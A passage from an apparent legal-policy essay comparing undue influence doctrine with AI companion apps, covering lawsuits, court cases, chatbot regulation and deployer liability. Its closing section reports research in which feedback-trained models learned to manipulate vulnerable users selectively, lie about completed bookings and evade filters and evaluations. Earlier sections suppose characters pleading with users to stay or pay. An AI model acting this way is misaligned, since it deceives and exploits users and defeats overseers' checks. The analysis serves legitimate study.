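Google disputes important parts of this account. In *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit*, it concedes that AI models are not perfect but maintains that Gemini told him it was AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. According to Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit*, a spokesperson described the chats as part of a lengthy fantasy role-play. The complaint alleges that no safeguard was ever activated.

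In May 2026 Google asked the judge to dismiss the case. Its main argument is that the claims really concern the chatbot's output, and that such claims have consistently failed under product liability law (MLex, *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide*, 2026). Google also relies on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The plaintiffs answered in June that Gemini's outputs "are not speech at all" (MLex, *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue*, 2026). By mid-July Google had filed its reply (MLex, *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case*, 2026), and the judge had not yet ruled on the motion.

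If the allegations are true, the outcome plainly calls for explanation, because only two months earlier he had been asking for help with travel plans. But the change in his behaviour does not establish the cause, since a mental illness can also change someone that quickly. Undue influence law would not help his family much either, because the suit is about a death, not a transaction that a court could undo.

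Google's gain is harder to identify, since a user's death ends his use of the product. The complaint places that gain in the conversations before the death, alleging that Google designed Gemini to "maximize engagement through emotional dependency". *A new lawsuit claims Gemini assisted in suicide* (Jones, 2026) also reports the allegation that Google did so to dominate the market.

If a court accepted this, Google's gain and the man's death would both have come from his dependence on Gemini, which would have kept him talking and made him more likely to believe its replies. Google's gain from one user would be tiny compared with the loss of his life, but exploitation does not require the gain to be proportionate to the harm. A fraudster who takes a pensioner's last £50 has exploited her even though he gained little.

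The alternative is that Gemini continued a story regardless of where it led, and that Google did not benefit from his dependence. The death would then result from a terrible safety failure, but not from exploitation. Thongbue Wongbandue's death raised the same difficulty, although he exchanged far fewer messages with Meta's chatbot. Negligence and product liability law can deal with harm even when nobody profits from it. An auditor who tested a companion only for exploitation could pass one that was dangerous.

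### Whose motives count as ordinary

American critics have long complained that "unnatural" gifts are often just gifts that a judge or jury finds distasteful. The idea of an unnatural gift goes back to Roman law, which let disinherited children challenge a parent's will on the pretence that the parent had been insane, because leaving them out went against natural affection.

In *Why the Testamentary Doctrine of Undue Influence Should Be Abolished*, Spivack (2010) argues that American courts still use the doctrine to protect conventional families. She draws on Melanie Leslie, who argues that courts strike down wills that defy social norms, and Ray Madoff, who thinks the doctrine exists to keep wealth in families. She also cites Jeffrey Sherman's 1981 article on gay will-makers. If a man leaves everything to his male partner of thirty years, jurors who do not regard the two as a couple may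 see a gift to an outsider.

Spivack tests her view on a case that seems to count against it. Rose Lakatosh, an elderly woman in Pennsylvania, lived alone and was estranged from her family. Roger Jacobs befriended her, visited at least once a day and ran her errands. She called him an "angel of mercy" and left him all but $1,000 of her $268,000 estate. The court refused to uphold the will. Spivack thinks that upholding it would have been less unjust than it looks, because Jacobs had kept Lakatosh company when her relatives had not.

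Gratitude could explain Lakatosh's will, but not the transfers Jacobs made while she was alive. He used a power of attorney to move more than $128,000 of her money to himself and a girlfriend she did not know about. Lakatosh ended up living in squalor, with her taxes unpaid. A court could object to those transfers without taking a view on who ought to inherit from a lonely woman.

The bias may have weakened since Spivack wrote. In nearly 7,000 recent probate and trust cases in California, the results had no meaningful link to the parties' relationship to the person whose property was in dispute. But these cases come from one state, and court records may not include partners who gave in when relatives threatened to sue.

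People who love an AI character are an obvious next target. Anyone who thinks it absurd to love software will find almost any payment for an AI companion unnatural, and relatives who hope to inherit have reason to encourage that view. Suppose a woman of sixty spends £100 a month on her companion, and her brother spends the same on a football club. Only she is likely to have to explain her spending, even though neither the character nor the club returns their love.

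A fairer test would look for a change in what the user gives, such as a sudden run of gifts, and judge that change by her own standards. It would not treat the relationship itself as an outcome that needs explaining. If she decided while away from the app that £100 a month was about right, spending £600 in a month would need explaining, but spending £100 would not. The test should also compare her spending with that of other people who love their companions but use apps that do not plead or threaten. What the general public would pay is irrelevant, just as her brother's spending on football is not suspicious merely because most people would spend less.

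Lost friendships are harder to judge fairly. Families sometimes blame a partner they dislike for a relative's absence when the family drove the relative away, and they could blame a companion app in the same way. An auditor should check whether the character criticized the user's friends or acted hurt when she went to see them. If it did neither, she may prefer its company to theirs.

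## Consent, disclosure and independent advice

A woman who spends £600 on her AI companion in a month, when her usual limit is £100, may simply have known what she was buying and wanted it. A deployer could say the same of most of its users. People who received surprising gifts have made this argument in court for two centuries, and judges accept it only if the giver's decision was free as well as informed.

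Lord Nicholls said in Etridge that a solicitor's advice will normally make someone understand what they are about to do, but that a person can fully understand a large gift "and yet still be acting under the undue influence of another". The House of Lords therefore treated outside advice as one piece of evidence among others. A judge has to decide on the facts whether the advice had "an emancipating effect", meaning it freed the person from the influence.

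A wife who has heard the risks may take them for reasons of her own, and her solicitor does not have to stop her. Lord Nicholls said the solicitor should withdraw only if it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously wronging her. He agreed with an earlier judge, Lord Justice Fletcher Moulton, that independent advice does not mean independent approval. He thought the Court of Appeal had gone much too far in saying that a solicitor should make sure the client is free from improper influence and refuse to continue if she is not.

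It is hard to interpret the choice of someone who hears good advice, understands it and rejects it. She may be using the freedom that Lord Nicholls defended, or she may still be under an influence that the advice could not remove.

### The bride who signed anyway

The High Court of Australia's *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017) concerns such a person. Ms Thorne (both names are pseudonyms) was a 36-year-old Eastern European with no substantial assets. She met Mr Kennedy, a 67-year-old property developer worth at least $18 million, on a website for potential brides. He told her early on that if they married she would have to "sign paper", because his money was for his children. Seven months after they met, she moved to Australia to live with him.

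About eleven days before the wedding, Kennedy told Thorne that they were going to see solicitors and that there would be no wedding unless she signed an agreement. By then her parents and sister had flown in and her dress was ready. He waited in the car while an independent family lawyer, Ms Harrison, went through the terms with her. Thorne would get nothing if the couple separated within three years, and $50,000 if they separated later without children.

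Harrison told Thorne not to sign the agreement. Thorne understood her to mean that it was the worst agreement Harrison had ever seen. Thorne signed it anyway, four days before the wedding, and in November she signed a second, almost identical agreement, again against Harrison's advice. Kennedy rang Thorne during the November meeting to ask how much longer she would be.

The couple separated after nearly four years. The trial judge set both agreements aside, the family appeal court restored them, and all seven High Court judges set them aside again, though for different reasons.

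Five judges found undue influence. They asked how constrained Thorne had been in weighing and choosing between her alternatives, and accepted the trial judge's finding that she believed she had no choice. If the relationship ended, she would have "No job, no visa, no home, no place, no community". They also counted her rejection of the advice in her favour, because signing an agreement despite knowing that it is grossly unreasonable, even for an agreement of its kind, can be evidence of undue influence.

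Justice Gordon disagreed. Thorne had understood the agreement, wanted the marriage, and knew that Kennedy would marry her only on his terms. Gordon reasoned that if Thorne thought she had no other option, she was right, and that judging her options correctly did not suggest her will was impaired. Deep commitment to a shared life "is not of itself a loss of will". Gordon instead set the agreements aside for unconscionable dealing, because Kennedy had largely created Thorne's predicament and then taken advantage of it. The other five judges also accepted that ground.

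Justice Nettle also relied on unconscionable dealing. He thought the outcome would probably have been different if Kennedy had made his terms clear at the outset, before Thorne gave up her life abroad. The five judges observed that Kennedy gave his ultimatum without offering to help her and her family get home.

These two remarks suggest that Thorne's consent would have been more convincing if she had heard the agreement's terms while leaving was still easy, or if she had somewhere to go if she refused. Harrison could hardly have explained the agreement better.

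### Knowing that the partner is a machine

The best defence of companion apps is that users know they are talking to a machine and choose to continue. This is a good answer to an accusation of romance fraud, since most fraud victims would have chosen differently if they had known who was writing to them. But it is a poor answer to a claim of undue influence, which can succeed even when the person knows who they are dealing with, as Thorne did in *Thorne v Kennedy*.

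If the app tells the widower that the character will lose its memories of his wife at midnight unless he pays, he may say that he has no choice. Gordon could reply that the widower fully understood the offer and decided the memories were worth the money. The five judges would ask how constrained he was. His case would be much weaker than Thorne's, because he would keep his house, his daughter and his right to stay in the country if he refused.

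On either approach, showing how he came to decide would help the company more than showing what he knew. If the company had told him on his first evening that memory would cost extra, or had let him download the conversations for free, his decision to pay would be much better evidence of what he wanted.

Knowing that a companion is artificial does not seem to prevent attachment. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, conclude from earlier research that users typically know this and become emotionally involved anyway. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes the same pattern in users' own accounts. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, the researchers asked participants about "the AI", so nobody thought they were talking to a person. The warm models still made people more willing to confide in the AI and rely on it, for example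 by acting on its advice.

### What reminders can do

Several legislatures have nonetheless required chatbots to remind users that they are not talking to a human. None of the studies above compared users who received such reminders with users who did not, so they cannot show whether a reminder weakens an existing attachment.

The public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot protects them. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* quotes Laestadius as saying that "it would be a mistake to assume" that mandatory reminders will greatly reduce the risks for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, someone who has turned to a chatbot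 out of loneliness may feel worse when reminded that it is not human, though a reminder may do less harm in a calmer conversation.

Their article is an opinion paper and reports no experiment. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers want others to study how reminders affect the formation of emotional dependence and what wording works best. Until someone does, the cases for and against reminders are both plausible but unproven.

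Reminding users that they are talking to an AI may leave them better informed without making them more resistant to persuasion. In the experiments that Tomaino described, participants gave way more easily when they thought they were arguing with an AI.

The same problem is harsher in romance fraud. One man Whitty interviewed knew that such frauds existed and still believed in his second fraudster. He probably thought the general warning did not apply to him. Chatbot labels fail for a different reason, since users usually believe them. Victims who stayed attached after their fraudster confessed are a closer comparison.

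These cases show that knowing the truth does not always end an attachment. Warnings fail less often than these cases suggest, because people who heed a warning early seldom become victims for researchers to interview.

### What the companion laws require

JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, counts 16 American states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. New York and California were among the first. Fraser and colleagues describe California's law, SB 243, as closely following New York's, but the two differ in what they require for adults.

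China's rules go further. They took effect on 15 July 2026 (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*) and cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction. The last column below is based on the summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The American columns give the laws as enacted in 2025.

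| | New York | California (SB 243) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 15 July 2026 |
| Disclosure that the chatbot is artificial | To every user at the start of an interaction, but at most once a day | To anyone whom the chatbot would otherwise mislead, and to all known minors | To every user |
| Reminders | At least every three hours of continuing use | At least every three hours, for known minors only, with a suggestion to take a break | For users who show signs of excessive dependence: pop-ups saying that the content is AI-generated, and a notice for every two consecutive hours of use |
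| Dependence | No general duty to check for it | No general duty to check for it | A ban on inducing it, and reminders when it appears |
| Danger to the user | A protocol for suicidal thoughts, with referral to crisis services | A similar protocol, which the company must publish | A duty to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Exit | No specific rule | No specific rule | An easy way out, and no obstructing it by continuing the interaction |
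| Enforcement | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Regulators can suspend services and impose fines of up to about $30,000 |

China also bans emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. The banned conduct is close to exploitative relational influence, although the ban does not require anyone to benefit. The rules exclude services such as work assistants and question-answering tools when they do not provide continuing emotional interaction. This may be a weakness, because people become attached to general assistants too. JCOTS sees no meaningful policy distinction between a product sold as a companion and a chatbot that people use as one.

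### Rules that inform and rules that free

Disclosure at the start of a conversation only gives the user information. That information can still matter a great deal to someone like Thongbue Wongbandue, who repeatedly asked Meta's chatbot whether it was real, as long as the chatbot does not contradict the disclosure. The widower learns nothing new from it, because he already knows he is talking to an AI.

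Most reminders only repeat the disclosure that the content is artificial. The Chinese notice about time is a little more useful, since a person deep in conversation may not realise that two hours have passed, and an interruption gives them a moment to reconsider. But another pop-up saying that the content is artificial is an odd response to signs of dependence, because ignorance of that fact is unlikely to be why the person is dependent.

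The Chinese exit rule gives users distance from the character, which information cannot provide. Lord Nicholls required a wife's solicitor to see her face to face without her husband there, because she needed to think about the transaction away from the person who wanted it. An app that closes when asked separates the user from the character in much the same way. The rule should stop a character from answering a goodbye with "I want to say one more thing", the tactic that kept people chatting longest in the farewell experiments.

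It is less clear that the exit rule covers cancelling a subscription, where the company has more to lose. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* suggests a wider version for teenagers, with clear ways to delete the chatbot's memories, reset the relationship, set boundaries, or leave without guilt. Adults could use the same controls. The widower would also need a way to take his conversations with him, since he may be afraid of losing everything he has said about his wife.

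The duty to call an emergency contact is the only one that brings another person into the relationship. Chinese providers have to act when a user's life is in danger, and Latham & Watkins also mentions the risk of major property loss. A daughter who learns that her father is about to spend his savings could give him something close to independent advice. But the call comes only in an emergency, and it may reveal a relationship he had kept private.

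### The adult who chooses it

Someone who loves an AI companion may find much of this insulting. Novel readers are not reminded every two hours that the characters are fictional, and nobody tells a widow at her husband's grave that he cannot hear her. Adults often form unwise attachments, and they do not owe anyone a justification. Lord Nicholls declined to require solicitors to certify that a wife was free of her husband's influence, partly because many wives would be "understandably outraged" by the necessary questions.

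The research supports this objection. Fraser and colleagues find little evidence for the stereotype that users are socially deficient. Loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an intense relationship with a chatbot, and companions often supplement human relationships instead of replacing them.

Heavy use alone doesn't show that an AI companion exploits a user's attachment. In the 21-day trial that De Freitas cites, a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games had been more habit-forming than the companion. If attachment grows while enjoyment fades, that is also weak evidence of exploitation. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement wears off in good human relationships too, while attachment deepens.

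The legal remedy can demean the person it protects. Before the High Court decided Thorne's case, a reader commenting on Bloore in *Pressure, Influence, and Exploitation in Thorne v Kennedy* wondered whether the law would risk "infantilising the plaintiff" if no amount of advice could ever have let Kennedy rely on the agreement. That worry is associated with Peter Birks. Five judges later described Thorne as powerless. Gordon avoided saying that Thorne's will had given way, which seems more respectful, but even she held that Thorne could not make a rational judgement to protect her own interests.

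The objection is very strong against rules aimed at the attachment itself, such as a ban on romantic AI companions for adults. It also counts against repeated reminders, unless evidence shows that they help. It is much weaker against rules about what the deployer does. A character that pleads with a woman to stay after she has said goodnight is disregarding her choice to leave, and a law against such pleading would still let her come back the next day.

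Undue influence law also leaves most of the choice with her. A transaction obtained by undue influence is voidable, so it stands unless somebody asks a court to undo it. She can keep what she bought even if a court would have given her the money back. After her death, her relatives may object, as John Buttress's relatives did when the administrator of his estate brought the claim.

The hard case is a user who wants the character to plead with her. JCOTS recommends protective defaults along with options that accommodate users' preferences, so pleading could be off unless the user turned it on. She may feel differently a year later, so she would need a way to turn it off without asking the character. Even when pleading is on, the character should not plead about money or about her leaving the app.

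### Who could advise a lonely user

Lord Nicholls set out the minimum that a wife's solicitor should cover: what the documents mean for her, how serious the risks are, that the decision is hers, and whether she wants to go ahead. If the widower were thinking of buying the £8,000 lifetime package, an adviser could adapt this by discussing what would happen to the character if the company closed or changed the model, how much of his savings would be left, and whether he would still want the package if his conversations were safe whether or not he bought it.

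Nobody would pay an adviser to discuss a £25 gift. For small purchases, a day's delay and a plain sales page without the AI character would be more sensible. The delay would also show whether the user still wanted the gift the next day.

It is unclear who should advise him on the larger sum. His daughter knows him best, but she may expect to inherit the £8,000, and he may already have heard her opinion of the app. A solicitor or financial adviser has no such interest and can explain the terms, but may have little to say about grief. Other users would understand him and not look down on him, but many of them are attached to the same product.

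A therapist or bereavement counsellor is better placed to discuss why he wants the package. Some already see people in his position. JCOTS cites an American Psychological Association survey in which 35% of psychologists reported having patients who used chatbots as an additional mental health professional. But he would have to seek one out, and he has no reason to if he is content with his evenings.

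Another AI system could at least be available at midnight, when the offer appears, but it would not be independent if the same company ran it. A rival company's assistant might be independent, but it could also flatter him into doing what he already wanted, or try to keep him talking to serve its maker's interests. Fletcher Moulton wanted advice to come from entirely outside "the suspected atmosphere", and a second chatbot on the same phone is still close to it.

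Even an excellent adviser may fail for the same reason Harrison did. A widower who learns the truth about the package still faces the same empty evening if he refuses it. A volunteer who visited every Tuesday might make refusing easier without ever mentioning the app. New York's Office for the Aging, which already gives AI companions to older people, could also offer them a visitor.

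## Who answers for the influence

Some users will pay too much whatever advice they get, and someone must then decide who should repay them. Suppose the widower's character pleads with him one night and he buys the £8,000 lifetime package. He cannot sue the character that influenced him, which owns nothing and is not a legal person. The deployer, which has his money, can say that it never told the character to plead and that nobody at the company knew it had. A court looking for one party that both influenced him and meant to profit might find nobody.

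Paterson and Bant note that humans set the character's purpose. But a purpose as general as keeping users interested does not settle who should answer for a particular plea.

People also influence each other for a third person's benefit. How judges treat the third person depends mainly on whether that person gave anything in return.

### A gift that someone else obtained

In the Australian case Wu v Wu (2024), a mother influenced a father, and their daughter got the house. Bigwood sets out the facts. Mr and Mrs Wu owned a house in Canberra together, and in 2009 they transferred it to Angela, their favoured daughter of two, who was living abroad. She never paid the $1.225 million price stated in the documents. Mr Wu was 85 and had no other significant assets. His English was poor, he left financial decisions to his wife, and he had no independent advice. Mrs Wu died in 2018, and he sued Angela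 in 2020.

The appeal court found that Mrs Wu had a dominant influence over her husband and that ordinary motives did not explain so large a gift. Angela then had to show that he had made up his own mind, and she produced no substantive evidence. She lost whether or not she knew what her mother had done, because she had given nothing for the house, which made her a "volunteer" in legal terms. The court ordered her to hold half the property on trust for her father, a share it chose after weighing everyone's interests, including those of his late wife.

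The rule goes back at least to Bridgeman v Green (1757). Green used undue influence to get money from Bridgeman and shared it with his own relations. Nobody suggested that Green's wife or brother had influenced Bridgeman, but they had to give up their shares too. The judge, Wilmot, said that dividing a gift among friends and relations did not purify it.

In these cases, courts take a gain away without blaming the person who holds it. Angela might have been innocent, and the court did not need to decide her father's other claim, that she had behaved unconscionably herself. If the widower sent the company £5,000 as a present for his character, the company would be in much the same position as Angela, and not knowing about the character's pleading would be no defence. He would still have to persuade a court that a character can exert undue influence.

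However, most users buy something, and a company that has sold them a service is not a volunteer in the legal sense, because it gave something in return. A closer comparison is a third party that also gave something of value for what it received.

### When a lender is put on inquiry

A bank that takes a mortgage on a house has lent money in return. If a husband bullied his wife into signing the mortgage, the bank can usually keep its rights unless it knew enough to be obliged to take precautions. English lawyers say that a bank that knew this much was "put on inquiry". The most recent authority on when this happens is the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025).

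Catherine Waller-Edwards was emotionally vulnerable when she met Nicholas Bishop, a builder, in 2011. She owned a home worth about £600,000 with no mortgage and had £150,000 in savings. He persuaded her to exchange both for a house he was building, which was already security for a debt he owed. That debt rose from £78,000 to £220,000.

In 2013 Bishop applied to remortgage the new house for £440,000, and the bank advanced £384,000. The bank understood that £233,000 would pay off the existing mortgage and £100,000 would help buy the couple another home. It also required him to pay off a car loan of £25,000 and a credit card debt of £14,500. Without the bank's knowledge, £142,000 went to his former wife as a divorce payment. The couple later separated and Bishop moved out. His partner could not keep up the mortgage payments from her pension of about £7,000 a year, and the bank sued for possession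 in 2021.

The trial judge found that Bishop had unduly influenced her, which nobody challenged, but he ruled for the bank. Under the earlier cases, a bank is put on inquiry when a wife guarantees her husband's debts, but normally not when a couple borrow together, as Mr and Mrs Pitt appeared to. This loan had elements of both. The bank knew that £39,500 would pay Bishop's personal debts, but that was about a tenth of the total, and the judge thought the loan as a whole was a joint one. Two higher courts agreed.

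All five Supreme Court judges disagreed. Lady Simler held that a lender is put on inquiry whenever more than a trivial part of a loan to a couple visibly pays off one partner's debts. She reasoned that guaranteeing a partner's debts for nothing carries the same risk of undue influence whether or not the couple borrow more money at the same time. It also did not matter that Waller-Edwards might have enjoyed rides in the car, because she had taken on a debt that was not hers for nothing in return, and the bank could see that from the application.

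The steps then required of the lender are modest:

1. It writes to the wife directly, explaining that it needs a solicitor's written confirmation that she has had the transaction explained to her, and that she will not be able to dispute it afterwards.
2. It asks her to choose a solicitor, who may be the one already acting for her husband if she is content with that.
3. It supplies information about the husband's finances, and does not lend if he refuses to allow this.
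4. It waits for her reply and the solicitor's confirmation before going ahead.
5. If it suspects that someone has misled her or that she is not acting freely, it tells her solicitor why.

A bank that is put on inquiry must take steps to reduce the risk of a wrong, but despite the term, it need not inquire into whether one has occurred. It does not have to ask about the marriage or find out whether the husband is a bully. If it skips the required steps and a wrong did occur, it may lose its security. Madge-Wyld and Allan (2025), in *Banks Beware!*, conclude that the mortgage had to be set aside, but the judgment left the remedy for the parties to agree or the county court to decide.

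### What would put a deployer on inquiry

Lady Simler wanted a rule that lending staff could apply without judgement, and a deployer handling millions of small payments needs one even more. A reasonable equivalent would be a rule that applies to any sale in which the character takes part. The deployer's system can record that the character mentioned a purchase, or that its face appeared on the sales screen, without anyone reading the rest of the conversation or estimating how lonely the user is.

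Such a sale would oblige the deployer to do roughly what a bank does. The deployer would repeat the offer in its own name, outside the chat, say plainly what the user would get and lose, and wait for an answer. Requiring a solicitor for a £25 gift would be absurd, and for a very small purchase repeating the offer might be unnecessary too. But the deployer would have to use the running total to judge what is trivial, since 14 gifts at £25 come to £350.

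Banks must inquire further when a particular case raises what the Supreme Court calls red flags, meaning signs that something may be wrong. A deployer is likely to have many more of these signs than a bank, because it records what people do after each message. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the models behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta logged whether a user wrote back within ten minutes, reacted with a heart or a thumb, or sent written feedback, and it trained separate models to predict these reactions.

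*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash. After each reply, the system predicts 39 things about the user, such as whether he will agree, complain, gain an insight, abandon the session or come back within a few days.

With records like these, a deployer could see that the widower had started to cancel four times and stayed each time after a plea. It could also have a complaint from his daughter. The most revealing record would be the result of an experiment in which pleas kept people from cancelling.

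In *Waller-Edwards*, Lady Simler accepted that probably only a minority of wives who guarantee their husbands' debts are being exploited. A bank must still take the steps for every one of them, because it knows that this type of transaction is risky and the steps impose little burden. A deployer might argue that knowing about a pattern is different from knowing about the widower, but that argument would not have helped the bank in *Waller-Edwards*.

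If a company's duty depends on red flags, the company can avoid it by not looking for them. Lord Hobhouse warned in Etridge that banks may not ignore evidence of higher risk, but his warning does little about evidence a company has deliberately not collected. A rule triggered by the type of sale would apply whether or not the company had collected that evidence.

### How far the deployer resembles a daughter or a bank

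| | Wu v Wu | *Waller-Edwards* | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who influenced | Mother | Partner | Character |
| Who was influenced | Father | Ms Waller-Edwards | User |
| Third party that gained | Daughter | Bank | Deployer |
| What the third party gave | Nothing | A loan | A service |
| Its power over the influencer | None that mattered to the result | None | Sets the persona, chooses the model and can change both |
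| Knowledge needed before it loses | None | Enough to be put on inquiry | Unsettled |

If the widower has talked to the character every night for a year, a full refund would be unfair to the deployer, which paid to run the service. A court could instead deduct a fair price for what he used. If new users pay £10 for the memory feature and he paid £30, he would get £20 back. Virtual gifts are harder to value. The deployer would say that it sold him a picture and a message of thanks, but a picture that vanishes after a day does little to justify a price of £25.

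The deployer's power over the character counts heavily against the deployer. It chooses the character, writes its lines and can replace it overnight with a less demanding one, whereas no bank had that power over Nicholas Bishop. In Barclays Bank v O'Brien, decided with Pitt's case in the 1990s, Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that a wronged wife can succeed against a lender if it had notice of the wrong or if the husband was acting as its agent. A company whose own salesman pressures a customer falls under the second ground, so it cannot defend itself by saying that it didn't know.

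Software isn't a person, so it cannot be an agent in the full legal sense. But it would be strange if a company could escape responsibility for high-pressure selling by replacing the salesman with an AI character. The duties of banks are therefore better seen as a minimum for deployers, since a deployer designed the character that influences the user, while a bank has duties even when it has never met the person exerting the influence.

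The comparison with a bank suits companies further from the conversation. An app store may take a share of the £8,000 but have no say in what the character writes. In the invented romance fraud, the man behind "Elena" pays a monthly fee to the company that supplies the language model. He chose the lie, so he is plainly the one who exploits the widower. His supplier should be put on inquiry if he uses the same account to court forty people under forty names, although a fraudster who spreads the work over several accounts may never show that pattern on any one of them.

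Some platforms let users write the characters. In Chen and Hiniker's interviews, a character's threat of suicide frightened one woman. Another user had written that character, basing it on a book. The platform should answer for the influence as a deployer, because it chose the model, set the message limits and sold the subscriptions. It might call the user who wrote the character the influencer, but that user probably earned nothing from the woman.

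### Intention without a mind

A company can owe money back even if it did not intend the influence. Fines, damages and an accusation of exploitation are harder to justify without intent, and legal scholars disagree about what should replace intent when software does the influencing.

In their 2024 essay "The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions", Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law already has two ways to deal with entities that have no single human mind. It can ascribe an intention to them, or it can ignore intention and hold someone to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. Ayres and Balkin mostly favour the second approach, applied to the people and companies who design and use the software. In the widower's case, a court would ask whether a reasonable deployer would have tested how its character responds to cancellations.

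In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay reject the view that an AI system's lack of a mind settles the question of its intentions, and they cite that essay as an example of it. They think intention in law has never described what goes on inside a mind. Judges use it to decide when a promise binds, how much blame someone deserves and who should bear a risk. In Lucy v Zehmer, a 1954 American case, a man said he had been joking when he signed away his farm. The court held him to the agreement because his words and actions would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious. Companies can also commit crimes that require intent.

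On their account, a court could treat a plea as intentional for a limited purpose, and attribute it to the company that deployed the model, without deciding whether the model has a mind. Suppose the character pleads when the widower tries to cancel, pleads harder when he hesitates, and stops when he gives in. A human who behaved like that would struggle to deny that he meant to keep the money coming. The risk is that a court decides the result first and then calls the conduct intentional to fit, so a judge would need to say which facts about the conduct justified the label.

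Gervais and Nay do not want AI systems to become legal persons. Employers already answer for their employees, and American statutes recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make without human review. They see no need to make the AI system a defendant when a person or company can already be sued under these rules. Their disagreement with Ayres and Balkin is therefore smaller in practice than it looks, since on both views the widower sues the company.

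Elise Bant, Paterson's co-author, has a theory of corporate fault, called systems intentionality, that fits deployers particularly well. A company has no mind apart from its people, but the systems of conduct it adopts show what it is trying to do, even when no single employee knew the whole plan. For example, a bank that automatically charges fees to dead customers cannot dismiss the charges as a series of accidents once they are part of how it operates.

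Applying the theory to a companion app would mean examining how the company decides which version of a model to release. If it tests several versions and releases whichever holds users longest, without ever checking how that version does it, then holding users is the purpose of the system, even if staff say the purpose is friendship. This alone doesn't show that the company intended to exploit anyone, since a restaurant also keeps the dishes that bring people back. The case for intent would be stronger if the company had seen evidence that the version it chose held users by frightening them, and released it anyway.

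Intention matters least in product liability. Gordon-Tapiero argues in *A Liability Framework for AI Companions* that a companion designed to maximise engagement and encourage dependence could count as defectively designed, and that a company that knows its product harms vulnerable users should at least warn them. American courts traditionally treated software as information or a service instead of a product, which made such claims difficult. Gervais and Nay report that this is changing. They examine *Garcia v Character Technologies*, in which a federal judge in Florida let claims over a teenager's suicide go forward in 2025.

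Product liability would apply even if nobody chose the model's conduct, because it depends on whether the design was unreasonably dangerous. It is better suited to deaths and injuries than to the widower's £8,000 loss, since American product law generally does not compensate people for money lost on a bad purchase. Warnings would not help him much either if he already knows what he is dealing with. Gordon-Tapiero's proposal also needs a way to tell dependence from ordinary fondness, or every companion that people come to love will look defective.

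### How training can reward exploitation

All of these theories have to address the claim that nobody planned the conduct. The claim can be true, because a common way of training language models can produce exploitation without anyone intending it. The model generates different replies, people or other software score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Over many rounds, this reinforces whatever conduct scored well, even if nobody would have approved of it.

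An invented example shows why such a model might single out dependent users. Suppose 2% of users are dependent on their character. When these users say goodnight, 80% approve of a plea to stay and 50% approve of a plain goodbye. Among everyone else, 30% approve of the plea and 50% approve of the goodbye.

| What the character does | Calculation | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|
| Says goodbye to everyone | 50% of all users | 50.0% |
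| Pleads with everyone | 0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 30% | 31.0% |
| Pleads only with dependent users | 0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 50% | 50.6% |

Pleading with every user would go very badly, and the company would soon notice. A model that pleads only with dependent users scores best, but by so little that the company might never notice the difference in its overall figures. Training will tend to produce this selective pleading if the model can tell from the conversation which users are dependent.

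*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen, at least with simulated users. The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation with the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers retrained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

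The experiments covered four settings. In one, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use. In the others, the model advised people who were considering something harmful, discussed politics, or tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Harmful conduct appeared within a few rounds in all four. The therapy model encouraged users to give in to temptation, and the booking model falsely told users that it had booked their ticket.

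The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward bad advice. The model learned to encourage those users and kept giving the rest sensible advice. At first the users' descriptions made them sound gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the effect did not depend on that cue. This resembles how fraudsters screen their targets, except that nobody had asked for any screening.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour worked poorly. The researchers mixed in ordinary safety training data, up to three-quarters of the total in some runs, with little effect. They also had a second model remove harmful conversations before each round. This helped in some settings, but in the booking task it taught the model to replace lying about the ticket with a subtler tactic, talking people out of their trips. For example, the model asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

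Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the retrained model scored no worse than the original. An auditor posing as an average customer could miss a companion's exploitation for the same reason.

When Williams and colleagues asked the model to reason privately before replying, it sometimes described steering a user, and it nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. This written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, and the researchers declined to treat it as proof of intent. A court should be equally careful about inferring intent from such reasoning, including when it sounds kind.

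The experiment was artificial in other ways. The users were simulated, so none had a real attachment to the model. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and training became unstable when they were longer. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The experiment shows that training a model to seek approval can be dangerous, but it doesn't measure how often companies' products have gone wrong in this way.

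### What researchers have found since

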